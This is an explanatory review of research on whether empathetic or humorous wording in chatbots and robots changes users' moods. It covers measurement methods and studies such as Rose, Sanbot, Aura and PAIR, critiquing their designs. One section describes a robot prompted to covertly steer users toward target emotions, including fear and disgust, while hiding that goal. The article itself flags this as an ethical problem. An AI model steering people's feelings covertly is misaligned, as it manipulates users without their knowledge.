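# Empathetic and Humorous Language in Social Agents: Whether It Changes How Users Feel

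## What social agents are and how users' feelings are measured

A social agent is a computer system that holds a conversation with a person, such as a text chatbot, a voice assistant, an animated character on a screen, or a robot. Designers often make these systems communicate in ways meant partly to change how the person feels. For example, a customer-service bot may apologise for a delay, or a tutoring robot may joke about its own spelling. Researchers have worked on such systems since the early 1990s (Lim and Yalçin, *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, 2026). The early ones had very little language and relied on facial expression, posture and tone of voice. Large language models, which learn to write fluent replies from huge amounts of text, have since made caring or playful wording easy to produce. Testing whether that wording changes anyone's mood is surprisingly difficult.

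In psychology, affect is how a person feels at a given moment, including both short emotions, such as a flash of irritation, and longer, vaguer moods. Empathetic language names, accepts or shares the user's feelings, or offers comfort. Humorous language includes jokes, playful remarks, funny anecdotes or self-mockery by the agent. If a user types "I didn't get the job," a plain reply would be "Thank you for the update. Shall I show you other openings?" An empathetic reply might be "I'm sorry. You put weeks into that, and it must sting." A humorous reply might be "Their loss. I'd apply myself, but I can't hold a coffee cup."

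### Why a machine's words might move anyone

The media equation, a hypothesis Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass put forward in the 1990s, holds that people respond to computers and other media much as they respond to other people, automatically and without believing that the machine is human. The idea is also called "computers are social actors", or CASA. If it holds, a chatbot's condolences should comfort a user for the same reason that a friend's do. Early experiments seemed to support it. According to the summary in *Talking body*, people preferred computers that flattered them, and thought better of a computer when the experimenter called it a teammate.

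The best-known of these experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. Participants took a short lesson from a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. Ten people rated the lesson on that same computer, and ten others rated it on an identical one in the next room. The first group gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5), as if to avoid criticising the computer directly. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found ratings of 5.7 in both groups.

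Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty and fades once a technology becomes ordinary. Another possible explanation is that today's participants may assume that all computers share their data, in which case they might have been polite in both rooms. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the media equation should still apply to chatbots because they are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. A revised version of the theory, which *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes, drops the claim that people mindlessly apply the habits they use with each other to machines, and proposes that they gradually build separate ones. That seems plausible, but it weakens the prediction, because nobody could then infer how much comfort a machine can give from studies of people comforting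 each other. The politeness experiment also measured only what people said about a computer, not how they felt.

The other hypothesis is emotional contagion, in which people catch the feelings that others express. Lim and Yalçin distinguish affective empathy, an automatic, unconscious mirroring of other people's emotions, from cognitive empathy, a deliberate effort to understand another person's state of mind. For social agents, emotional contagion would mean that users mirror the emotion in the agent's words. Words alone may not be enough to cause this. Lim and Yalçin cite work on an animated character called M-Path, whose facial expressions were enough to give an impression of affective empathy, while language added nothing significant. That finding, too, is about how viewers perceived the character and doesn't show whether their own mood changed.

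The two hypotheses can predict opposite effects. If contagion dominates, a sorrowful reply should make a sad user sadder, whereas the media equation predicts that the reply will comfort them. An experiment that compares only "warm" with "neutral" wording cannot distinguish between the hypotheses.

### Asking people how they feel

The simplest method is to ask users a structured question about how they feel. On the affect grid (Russell, Weiss and Mendelsohn, 1989), a person marks a single X in a square. The horizontal position gives valence, from unpleasant on the left to pleasant on the right, and the height gives arousal, from sleep at the bottom to frantic excitement at the top. The instructions, reproduced in CUNY's *The Affect Grid* (2024), place joy and excitement at the upper right, stress at the upper left, depression at the lower left and relaxation at the lower right. Someone who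 has just had a mildly pleasant surprise would put the X slightly above and to the right of centre. The layout draws on *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980), which argued that feelings fall in a circle, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90 and distress at 135.

The grid suits this subject because comfort and humour should affect people differently. A comforting reply to an anxious user would, if it worked, shift the X right and down, whereas a good joke might shift it right and up. But some participants struggle to turn a feeling into a point on an abstract scale, and researchers struggle to turn the point back into a named emotion, as *Happiness feels light and sadness feels heavy* notes. For example, fear and anger both sit at the upper left, so the X would barely move if an agent made a frightened user angry instead.

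The most popular questionnaire is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, started from 60 mood words and kept 20 that each tracked one kind of affect and hardly touched the other. Respondents rate how strongly they feel each word, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). The researcher then adds up two separate scores:

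- The positive score is the sum for attentive, interested, alert, excited, enthusiastic, inspired, proud, determined, strong and active.
- The negative score is the sum for distressed, upset, hostile, irritable, scared, afraid, ashamed, guilty, nervous and jittery.

The positive and negative scores each run from 10 to 50, and researchers do not subtract one from the other. Watson and colleagues found that the two are nearly independent, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.23, so a person can score high on both or low on both. A low positive score goes with sadness and lethargy, and a low negative score with calm. When 660 people, mostly students, rated how they felt "right now", the averages were 29.7 for positive and 14.8 for negative affect. A soothing chatbot can therefore lower the negative score of a typical participant in an ordinary mood by less than five points, which is one reason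 experimenters often upset people first.

Harmon-Jones, Bastian and Harmon-Jones (2016), in *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire*, object that the list leaves out "happy", "joyful", "sad" and "angry". Several of the positive words also describe activation more than pleasure, and a person can be alert, active and attentive under threat. Positive scores have even risen in people whom experimenters had made angry. A joke that irritated users could therefore raise the positive score slightly, while a reply that left someone quietly content might not raise it at all.

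Many studies of social agents instead ask a single question, such as "How do you feel at this particular moment?" This is quick and does not bore participants, but it loses an advantage of longer questionnaires, in which random errors tend to cancel out across items. Meier (2025), in *Can a 1-Item Scale for Psychotherapy Outcomes Be Psychometrically Robust?*, adds that people read the same question in very different ways. However, *The Use of Single-Item Ratings Versus Traditional Multiple-Item Questionnaires to Assess Mood* found that most single items agreed well with the longer subscales, provided that the item covered one clear thing, such as anxiety. A general question about how someone feels is broader than that.

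Any self-report can also be biased by the participant's wish to please the experimenter or to look good. Someone who fills in a mood scale right after talking to a sympathetic chatbot can guess what the experimenter hopes to find and may answer accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the aim demand characteristics. People also want to describe themselves favorably. Harmon-Jones and colleagues cite a study that paired PANAS words with opposites that sound equally good or bad, such as "proud" with "humble". The main pattern in how people described themselves in general followed the desirability of the words almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96. If the media equation is right, users will also give more positive answers when the agent itself asks the questions, so careful experimenters don't have the agent administer the mood scale.

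### Reading faces and bodies

Measures that don't rely on users' own reports help less than one might expect. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the link varies too much between people, cultures and situations for anyone to diagnose a feeling from a face, and the same limit applies to software that tries to do this. For example, a user may smile at an agent's joke out of politeness or because the joke is bad.

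Bodily signals have a similar limit, since none of them identifies a specific emotion. Heart rate and facial muscle activity follow valence, while sweating (measured as skin conductance) and pupil size follow arousal, according to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies and found that the body often reacts when experimenters induce an emotion, but that the pattern of reactions does not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. A researcher can infer from skin conductance alone that a joke stirred the user, but not whether the user found it funny or insulting.

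### Three outcomes that studies mix

Suppose a user finishes a chat and says that the bot was lovely. That is a statement about the bot. The user may feel exactly as miserable as before. Studies of social agents regularly run together three things:

- what the user feels, which the measures above try to capture
- how empathetic or funny the agent seems, which for empathy goes by the name of perceived empathy
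- whether the user likes or trusts the agent, or would choose to use it again

Lim and Yalçin report, for instance, that participants in a 2013 experiment strongly preferred an empathetic virtual counsellor to neutral and text-only versions. That preference is useful to a product designer, but it doesn't show whether the session improved anyone's mood.

In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) had sixty people talk to either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or a voice chatbot. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt that called for either an empathetic or a neutral tone. The conversation was about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in family and financial trouble. The team hoped participants would feel empathy for her, and measured this indirectly by asking how many hours they would volunteer to help. Separate scales measured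 perceived empathy, liking and trust. The average offer ranged from 3.0 to 4.6 hours across the four groups, and no outcome differed significantly.

With 15 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Perceived empathy did not differ either, with the neutral agents scoring slightly higher. This result is more telling, and a study that measured only volunteering would have missed it. If participants did not notice the empathetic tone, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a noticeable one.

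### Control conditions and effect sizes

Suppose 100 people who have had a bad day rate their mood from 1 to 7 before and after talking to a chatbot. Half of them get empathetic wording, and their average rises from 3.6 to 4.6. The other half get the same information from the same chatbot in plain wording, and their average rises from 3.6 to 4.2. So 0.6 of the first group's one-point rise can't be credited to empathetic language. A before-and-after change in one group also includes other effects: bad moods fade by themselves, people caught at a low point tend to drift back towards their usual level, telling someone about a problem can be a relief, and some participants will be trying to please.

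The second group, called the control condition, ideally gets the same agent and content without the empathetic or humorous wording. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the remaining gap of 0.4 is a fair estimate of the wording's effect.

Whether 0.4 is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway. The effect size d takes this into account:

d = (average of the empathetic group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

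The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. If it is 1.0 here, d is 0.4. If it were 2.0, the same gap would give a d of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random person from the empathetic chatbot group would report a better mood than a random person from the other group about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the wording had no effect. Some papers report g, which is d with a small correction for small samples.

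In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020) had 128 people join a fake social network where their profile got one "like" while the others averaged four. On a ten-word version of PANAS, positive affect fell from 16.8 to 14.0 and negative affect rose from 6.9 to 8.3. Half of the participants then discussed the experience with Rose, a scripted animated character with a synthetic voice, mostly by picking answers from menus. When someone reported that the others had not liked their profile, Rose said she was sorry and that the others had surely been distracted. The control group answered the same questions on a form and received the reply "Thank you for letting us know."

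Afterwards everyone rated their mood on a single seven-point question. De Gennaro and colleagues had switched scales so that participants would not recognise the first one and adjust their answers, but this meant nobody could calculate how much each person's mood had changed during the chat. Rose's group averaged 3.77 and the control group 3.45, both below the midpoint of the scale. The standard deviations were 0.89 and 0.82, which gives a d of 0.37. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from almost no effect (0.02) to a fairly large one (0.72).

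The cause of the difference is also hard to identify. The control group had no character, face or voice. Rose opened with small talk, including a joke about her singing and dancing, so her users got some humour along with the sympathy. The phrase "they were distracted" was kind, but it also gave the person a less hurtful explanation of what happened. De Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the presence of a chatbot together with its empathy. They recommend a follow-up in which the control group talks to a chatbot that doesn't try to cheer anyone up, and they expect the effect to be smaller.

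## How an agent tries to evoke a chosen emotion, step by step

Rose, the animated character who consoled people after they were snubbed on a fake social network, followed a script written by her designers. With a large language model, designers can instead specify a target emotion, the feeling the agent should evoke, and leave the wording to the model. In principle, the agent then repeatedly writes a reply, estimates how the user feels from their words or face, and adjusts the next reply if they don't yet feel the target emotion.

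Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and published its prompts in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, so it is a good example to follow step by step. The agent was a humanoid robot called Sanbot Elf, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which has since been replaced, wrote its side of the dialogue. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two unscripted conversations of about five minutes with the robot in a laboratory.

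### Setting the target

A few years ago, an agent that steered emotions needed its own training data. In *Towards Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogs with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) collected about 820,000 dialogues in which one speaker tries to lead the other from any starting emotion to a positive one. They trained a model on these to encourage positive emotion while avoiding abrupt changes of mood. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023) describes a model that learned from rewards instead. Its designers wanted it to push gradually harder, since always saying "I understand you" may be too weak to shift a mood and always saying "Come on" may be too strong. They treated the user's next message as indirect evidence of whether the last reply had worked.

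With a general-purpose model, a page of instructions replaces all this. In the Sanbot study, a researcher filled in three fields before each conversation:

- a topic (family, nature, animals or random)
- a role for the robot (friend, expert or psychologist)
- one of eight target emotions

The prompt then instructed GPT-4 to evoke that emotion through word choice, tone and context, and to steer the conversation towards whatever was likely to trigger it. GPT-4 had to stop once it judged that the user had felt the emotion, or after five exchanges, and it could never name the emotion. Not naming the emotion presumably keeps the robot from just telling people what to feel, but it also hides the goal from them, which is itself an ethical problem.

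In one published conversation, the robot began with a story about looking through old photos with its sister and finding one of them both dressed as superheroes. It then asked whether the user had any family photos with a story behind them. The user mentioned a trip to a theme park, and the robot asked what had been most exciting. "When we went on the roller coasters; it was great!" she replied. The invented anecdote probably mattered less than the question after it, which led the user to relive a happy day. Psychologists often ask people to recall a happy event to improve their mood in the laboratory, so a plainly worded question might have worked as well.

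### Writing the reply

A model can express an emotion in its text without making the reader feel it, and the expression is much easier to check than the feeling. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) compared ways of getting a model to write in a requested emotion. Without such a request, the model's tone ranged from neutral to joyful. Including one human-written example for each emotion worked best, scoring 0.785 for matching the request. Examples written by a language model scored 0.605, and an instruction to reason step by step scored 0.533. These scores describe only the text, so they don't show whether a reader would feel anything.

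Dragut and colleagues gave GPT-4 no examples of emotional wording. They went through the transcripts afterwards and found a different style for each target:

| Target emotion | Typical wording | Example from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Interjections and funny or happy anecdotes | "Haha, that sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| Sadness | Acceptance of the user's feelings, and emotional company | "It's normal to feel nostalgic" |
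| Surprise | Open questions and remarks about the unexpected | "Sometimes surprises are not exactly what we expect." |
| Anger | Direct statements about the outside cause | "That's really disappointing to hear." |
| Fear | Language that escalates the danger | "It must have been terrifying to hear that sound." |
| Disgust | Unpleasant examples | "Some species of insects feed on carrion." |

The patterns show what GPT-4 wrote when given a target emotion, but nobody compared them, conversation by conversation, with what the user then felt. Some of the replies also seem to follow the user's emotion instead of causing it. For example, the remark about a terrifying sound only makes sense as an answer to someone already telling a frightening story. The unpleasant examples also did not suit everyone. One user in a disgust conversation said, "I love insects, and I collect them."

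The wording used to make users sad is also what a supportive chatbot would use to relieve sadness. Rose told excluded people that she was sorry to cheer them up, while Sanbot, which was instructed to make people sad, told them that nostalgia was normal. If the same sentence can serve both purposes, its effect must depend heavily on what the user is talking about.

The wording for fear is further from what people would normally choose. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral by Default*, had 50 people act as a conversational agent and answer recorded voices expressing anger, sadness or fear. The frightened speaker had found a dead body in the woods at night and heard a branch snap. Most spoken replies were neutral or mildly positive, and hardly anyone answered fear with fear. The women's replies were more varied than the men's, with more open sympathy and reassurance. But the participants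 were told to calm or comfort the speaker, so the contrast with Sanbot mainly reflects their opposite goals. The exact proportions are also uncertain because software classified the emotion in the participants' voices.

### What the users felt

Before the first conversation, nine of the 20 people in the Sanbot study said they felt calm, seven attentive, three neutral and one surprised. The robot then tried to evoke surprise in seven conversations, disgust in five, anger in three, sadness in two, happiness in two and fear in one. The feelings people reported afterwards varied, and the most common were attention (five people), sadness (three) and calmness (three).

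The robot clearly failed to evoke disgust. Five conversations targeted it, but only one person in the whole study reported it. Based on the paper's overall totals, at most eight of the 20 first-round conversations produced their target emotion. The true number is lower if anyone reported a targeted emotion that the robot was trying to evoke in someone else.

In the second round, all 20 conversations targeted happiness, and 12 people reported feeling happy. Of the others, four felt calm, three attentive and one neutral. With so few participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Still, nobody had chosen happiness at the start of the session, so the change is probably not due to chance alone.

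Dragut and colleagues conclude that agents can effectively elicit specific emotions by adapting the theme and using structured language, such as empathetic or humorous wording. Their experiment can't support the claim about language because no group had the same conversations in neutral wording. The target emotion, the topic and the order also changed together between the two rounds. The happy conversations always came second, when people had got used to the robot, and always had a "random" topic instead of one such as nature. Dragut and colleagues also report that people's emotions depended heavily on the theme. Stories about pets brought joy, while talk of environmental damage brought sadness or anger, and people might well react that way without any emotional wording.

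The order of the questions could also have influenced the answers. After each conversation, people first said which emotion they thought the robot was trying to evoke, and then which one they had felt. Someone who had just answered "happiness" to the first question may have been more likely to repeat it for the second.

Other ratings barely moved between the rounds. On a five-point scale from frustrated to satisfied, people averaged 4.2 after the first conversation and 4.1 after the second. Their ratings of the robot's empathy were 4.0 and 3.9. If the first round had made many people angry or disgusted and the second had made them happy, satisfaction would probably have risen. These numbers fit better with two pleasant chats, the second on a happier subject, although people can also be satisfied with a sad conversation.

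Some of the published counts also conflict. The paper reports that two people mistook intended fear for surprise, but only one conversation targeted fear. Swapping the intended and perceived emotions doesn't fix this, because another entry would then require four fear conversations. The two rounds together contain seven reports of calmness, but the overall total is given as nine. The paper also lists ten happiness conversations in which people thought the robot was aiming for fear, disgust or surprise, which is hard to reconcile with so much cheerful wording. These problems don't change the 12 out of 20, but the breakdown by emotion deserves little weight.

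In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 university students to discuss studying, sleep and caffeine with NAO, a small humanoid robot. In one group, software identified the main emotion in each answer, and NAO asked its next question in a version written to match that emotion. The other group, a neutral comparison, heard plain versions of the questions. ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, had written the emotional versions in advance because generating them live took more than ten seconds and often changed the questions' meaning.

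Students found the matching robot much more emotionally responsive, with an average score of 29.1 against 22.3. But three people who rated the transcripts found no overall increase in emotion in the students' own answers. The experiment did not measure what the students felt.

Wording wasn't the only difference between the groups, because NAO's eyes changed colour with the emotion in the matching group and stayed dark in the other. Buracchio and colleagues also dropped three sessions in which the software had recognised emotions too poorly and five that had technical faults, all from the matching group, which left groups of 19 and 15 students. The results therefore reflect sessions in which the software recognised emotions unusually well.

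### Reading the user's state

Sanbot detected emotion in two ways. A small neural network called SilNet classified the user's facial expression. Every three turns, Sanbot also used a second prompt to have GPT-4 pick the most notable emotion in what the user had said. SilNet's result matched the user's own report in 23.8 per cent of cases, little better than the 16.7 per cent expected from random guessing. GPT-4's result matched in 45 per cent.

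These percentages cover different sets of conversations. SilNet had no category for attention, calmness or neutrality, so Dragut and colleagues left out the people who reported those states. Working backwards from their figures, SilNet was right in 5 of the remaining 21 conversations, while GPT-4 was right in 18 of all 40. On the same 21 conversations, GPT-4 was right 15 times, so reading words outperformed reading faces by a wider margin than in the published percentages.

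But GPT-4 did not detect users' emotions especially well either. Happiness was by far the most common report, with 14 of the 40. A detector that always answered "happiness" would have been right 35 per cent of the time overall, and in 14 of those 21 conversations. GPT-4 was right in only four more conversations overall, and in one more of the 21. It recognised happiness in 12 of 14 cases, but attention in only one of eight and calmness in two of nine. Its instructions may also have helped it, because they included the target emotion when it wrote the dialogues, and Dragut and colleagues don't report whether the analysis ran without those instructions.

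SilNet erred mostly toward disgust and anger, which it assigned to 25 of the 40 facial expressions. It classified five of the eight people who said they were attentive as disgusted. Dragut and colleagues attribute this to a "poker face" that people put on when they talk to a machine, either because they are concentrating or because the situation feels unnatural.

Concentration is the more convincing half of that explanation. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) notes that automatic tools often classify the brow movements of a concentrating person as negative emotion. But in that study, software detected a happy expression at the start of 21 conversations with a robot and 22 with a human partner, which counts against the idea that people generally show little expression in front of machines. The Sanbot study had no human partner for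 comparison, so SilNet may simply have performed badly on the faces of its participants, whose average age was 55. Most such networks learn from collections of photographs, and Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, warn that they may not work equally well across ages and cultures.

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) tested a system designed to detect from users' faces, in videos of them talking to a robot, when the robot had said something wrong. The system performed poorly, which is a serious problem for any agent that relies on the user's expression to tell whether a joke has failed.

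Words can also mislead an agent, because people talk about feelings they no longer have. One Sanbot user described having been scared, then finding the episode a little funny once it was clear that someone was all right. GPT-4 tended to treat words such as "scared" in old stories as the speaker's present mood. This is a particular problem here because the robot kept asking for stories about the past. An agent trying to evoke fear could hear a cheerful story about an old fright, conclude that it had succeeded, and stop.

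People struggle to read emotions from text too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then compared those labels with guesses by other people and by language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, language models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.40. Human readers scored 0.32 when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they differed on at least two of these. Newer models may do better, but some of the information needed to identify the writer's emotion probably isn't in the text.

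Arousal is particularly hard to detect. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' judgements of speech against what the speakers said they felt. On unscripted monologues, agreement was close to 0 for arousal and about 0.3 for valence, where 1 would be perfect. Valence agreement reached 0.8 for one language model when the speaker discussed something of great personal importance, although the same model had judged which monologues were important. For unimportant content, agreement was near zero.

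A more recent model shows the same gap between valence and arousal. In *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 adults used a conversational agent for 14 days while Claude Opus 4.8 estimated their emotions from typed or transcribed descriptions of events. Over 1,093 sessions, its estimates of valence correlated with the users' own ratings at 0.68 and were off by an average of 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.24. Instructing the model to reason through how the event had affected the person helped a little, as the correlation for valence was 0.64 without those instructions. A simple dictionary of emotional words reached 0.32.

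Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe the same two weeks in more detail in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*. The agent detects arousal poorly, partly because it transcribes speech before analysing it, which loses tone of voice. Some users said that the agent recognised the kind of feeling but misjudged its strength, and one user learned to choose milder words. An agent that can roughly detect valence but not arousal may detect that the user feels better, but not whether it has soothed or excited them.

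### Adapting the next reply

In the Sanbot study, the last step of the loop seems to have been largely missing. The prompt that generated replies had fields for the topic, role and target emotion, but none for the emotion the detectors found. GPT-4 apparently had to base any adaptation on the conversation so far. Dragut and colleagues list learning from users' reactions as future work.

Dragut and colleagues also describe how conversations went wrong. When a user became frustrated, the robot sometimes failed to move to something more constructive. At other times it pushed too hard, for example with forced jokes. Users then answered "yes" or "no", said that they didn't know what to say, or abruptly changed the subject. The paper suggests that an agent can recover by responding to short answers with more empathy or humour, but that could easily make things worse if a joke caused the short answers.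 A safer suggestion in the paper is that the agent should just ask how the conversation is going when the user's facial expression doesn't match their words.

Timing is another weak point. *Existential Crisis* (2025) describes a humorous NAO robot that used a small Llama model to act as a healthcare assistant. Most participants responded well to it, but some felt that its jokes didn't suit the context. Its witty replies also took long enough to cause awkward silences, and it occasionally misunderstood an ambiguous answer and said something unrelated. A better model would help with the misunderstandings, but the robot also needs to reply quickly because a late joke may not be funny.

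Other recent systems do use the detected emotion to adjust the reply. The fastest of them is Aura, which Schuchert and Holz tested with 20 people who were using a chatbot to learn confusing concepts. A webcam tracked the user's face while the answer appeared, and software estimated whether the person was engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. At the end of a sentence, Aura could switch style without waiting for the user to type. It could give an example, use simpler words, summarise, or acknowledge the user's frustration. None of the participants noticed the switches.

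Each person also used GPT-4o and Aura's underlying model, Llama-3, without any adaptation. Interactions took an average of 73 seconds with Aura, 100 with Llama-3 and 93 with GPT-4o. The effects on feelings were small. Frustration averaged 0.95 with Aura and 1.10 with Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. Valence was slightly but significantly higher with Aura than with Llama-3 (3.37 against 3.12). It isn't clear that reading faces was responsible, since people may simply like shorter explanations with more examples. A version of Aura that switched styles at random would have been a useful comparison.

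In *Closing the Affective Loop*, Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026) built a system that expressed sympathy aloud through Misty II, a small programmable robot. The system scored the valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control) of each word the user said, and read the user's face through a camera. It also scored the robot's last reply and movements. These estimates went into a prompt for GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, which produced a supportive reply of at most 15 words. The robot spoke the reply while making movements to suit the reply's emotion, and the system used the new estimates in the next turn.

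The comparison was better designed than in the Sanbot study. The control version was the same robot using the same prompt without the emotional estimates, and each of the five participants spent five minutes with each version, in random order. With the estimates, average ratings rose from 4.75 to 5.10 out of 7, and agreement with "I felt better" after the conversation rose from 4.0 to 4.8. Ratings of how much empathy the robot displayed were 5.6 for both versions. With only five people, the 0.8 gap in "I felt better" is four points in total, so one enthusiastic participant could account for most of it. Pang and colleagues report no significance tests and call the results preliminary.

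They also analysed the users' words for signs of recovery. After a negative turn, the next turn was less negative in every case with the full system, and in 72 per cent of cases without it. However, people usually follow a very negative remark with a milder one whatever the robot says. Across all turns, the users' words became slightly more negative with the full system and slightly more positive without it. Both results are weak evidence of how these five people felt, because the scores came from the same word dictionary that matched people's own ratings only loosely in the PAIR study.

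PAIR adapts more slowly, choosing a strategy for each conversation. If the event is mild and the user can control it, the agent usually suggests changing the situation, for example by starting with the easiest part of a task. If the user can't control the event, the agent suggests looking at it differently. For intense feelings, it suggests a distraction when the event is controllable and something physical, such as breathing exercises, when it isn't. The timing of the event can override these defaults. Quan and colleagues report that this kind of adaptation is still unusual. Of the six emotional-support systems with longer trials that they compare, only PAIR and a robot coach called VITA chose their approach based on the user's detected state.

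People's mood improved during PAIR sessions, especially when it started low. Valence rose by an average of 1.3 points out of 9 in sessions that started with negative feelings and fell by 0.1 in sessions that started with very positive ones. Anxious people became calmer and dejected people became more energetic. A helpful agent should achieve these changes, but roughly the same changes would occur if extreme moods drifted back towards normal without help. Quan and colleagues had no control group and acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

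Mood improvement did not detectably differ between the four strategies either. The choice of strategy may still matter, because the agent chose strategies to suit the situation instead of at random. People also did not feel better understood when the agent's numerical estimates of their emotions were more accurate. They valued being asked clarifying questions about what had happened and having their feelings acknowledged before any advice. An agent can apparently seem understanding while misjudging the user's mood by a point or two. But in sessions where users corrected something the agent had got wrong, their mood fell by an average of 0.3 points, while in the other sessions it rose by nearly 0.6.

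## Empathetic language: what it consists of and whether it improves mood

The people who used PAIR for two weeks valued having their feelings acknowledged before they got advice. But acknowledging a feeling is only one of several things an empathetic reply can do, and most experiments combine them.

| Kind of reply | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Expresses regret about the user's situation | "I am sorry to hear that." |
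| Recognising the feeling | Describes the situation as upsetting, from the outside | "That issue can be quite disturbing." |
| Claiming to share the feeling | Implies that it knows the feeling from the inside | "I understand your anxiety about the situation." |
| Validation | Treats the feeling as reasonable | "It is normal that you are curious about the differences." |
| Encouragement | Expresses confidence in the user | "I'm sure you chose a unique avatar!" |

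The examples of sympathy, recognition and shared feeling illustrate three versions of a health-advice chatbot described in Penn State's *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers*. The validating sentence comes from a Belgian vaccination chatbot, and the encouraging one comes from Rose, the animated character who comforted excluded people.

*Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (Liu and Sundar, 2018) was an early attempt to test kinds of empathy separately, using a health-advice chatbot. Each of 88 volunteers used one of four versions. One gave only advice, and the other three each added one kind of empathetic sentence. Volunteers preferred expressions of sympathy and shared feeling, while detached recognition of their feelings "did not quite work", in Sundar's words. Most volunteers did not believe that machines have emotions, and Liu thinks they took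 the kind phrases as courtesies.

The ranking is shaky because each version had only about 22 users. In the example of shared feeling, the chatbot says only that it understands the user's anxiety, not that it feels any, so the example is hard to tell apart from recognition. In a companion experiment, people read a finished conversation instead of having one. According to the summary in *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023), they found the chatbot less eerie when it said it felt sorry, but more eerie when it claimed to understand the user's feelings. All of these results are about what people thought of the chatbot, not how they felt.

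Some replies that sound caring can work against empathy. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) recommends that listeners encourage the speaker to say more, validate emotions and show understanding. It also recommends that they avoid giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing emotions. Rose's consolation was mixed by that standard, because she said she was sorry but then told people not to take it personally, which comes close to dismissing the hurt.

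Advice is harder to classify. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) count it as part of empathy if it helps the person regain control. They collected 3,652 replies to people who had received online abuse, ranging from "You're an idiot" to "You deserve to die". Some replies came from four language models, and the rest from ordinary people and mental health professionals. GPT-4o then rated how well each reply took the person's perspective, validated their emotions and encouraged action. The models scored far higher than ordinary people on validation (d = 4.5). When 431 people rated a sample of the replies, GPT-4o's own replies still scored higher than those of ordinary people, but the difference was much smaller (d = 0.59). GPT-4o apparently rates the kind of empathy that language models write more generously than people do.

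Readers also felt more heard and better able to cope after reading GPT-4o's replies, but they were imagining the abuse. The models' replies contained an average of 5.6 suggested ways of coping, compared with 1.3 in the human writers' replies, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra suggestions rather than the warmth.

### Empathetic and plain replies compared

In a 2020 experiment, people who talked to the chatbot Rose scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point mood scale than those who filled in a plain questionnaire (d = 0.37). But the control group didn't talk to a chatbot, so the difference can't be credited to Rose's empathy alone.

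Other details weaken the case that Rose's empathy improved mood. She told people who had felt bad about themselves that she hoped the conversation would lift their spirits, which made it obvious what answer the experimenters wanted. The gap between the groups also stayed at 0.32 points when De Gennaro and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 34 people who had not felt excluded at all. If those 34 were spread evenly between the groups, the gap among them must have been about the same, even though they had little need for consolation. This is weak evidence from a small group, but it suggests that Rose's company mattered at least as much as her sympathy.

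*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a better comparison by giving both groups a chatbot. The study was part of a class project, and its participants were 30 friends and relatives. Each received an imaginary computer problem, such as Word crashing whenever they opened it, and an imaginary state of mind, such as that of someone ending a rough day at work, then asked a chatbot for help. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced. In the emotion-sensitive version, a program called VADER scored how positive or negative each message was, and the score determined which of three tones GPT-3.5 had to use. The other version had instructions to always stay stoic and focus on the problem.

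Participants filled in PANAS before and after the chat. Their average rating for the negative words fell from 2.49 to 1.90 on the five-point scale, with no detectable difference between the two versions. About two thirds said the chatbot had solved their problem, again with no clear difference. But participants trusted the emotion-sensitive version more than the stoic one (4.1 against 3.1 out of 5) and were more willing to use it again (4.4 against 3.3).

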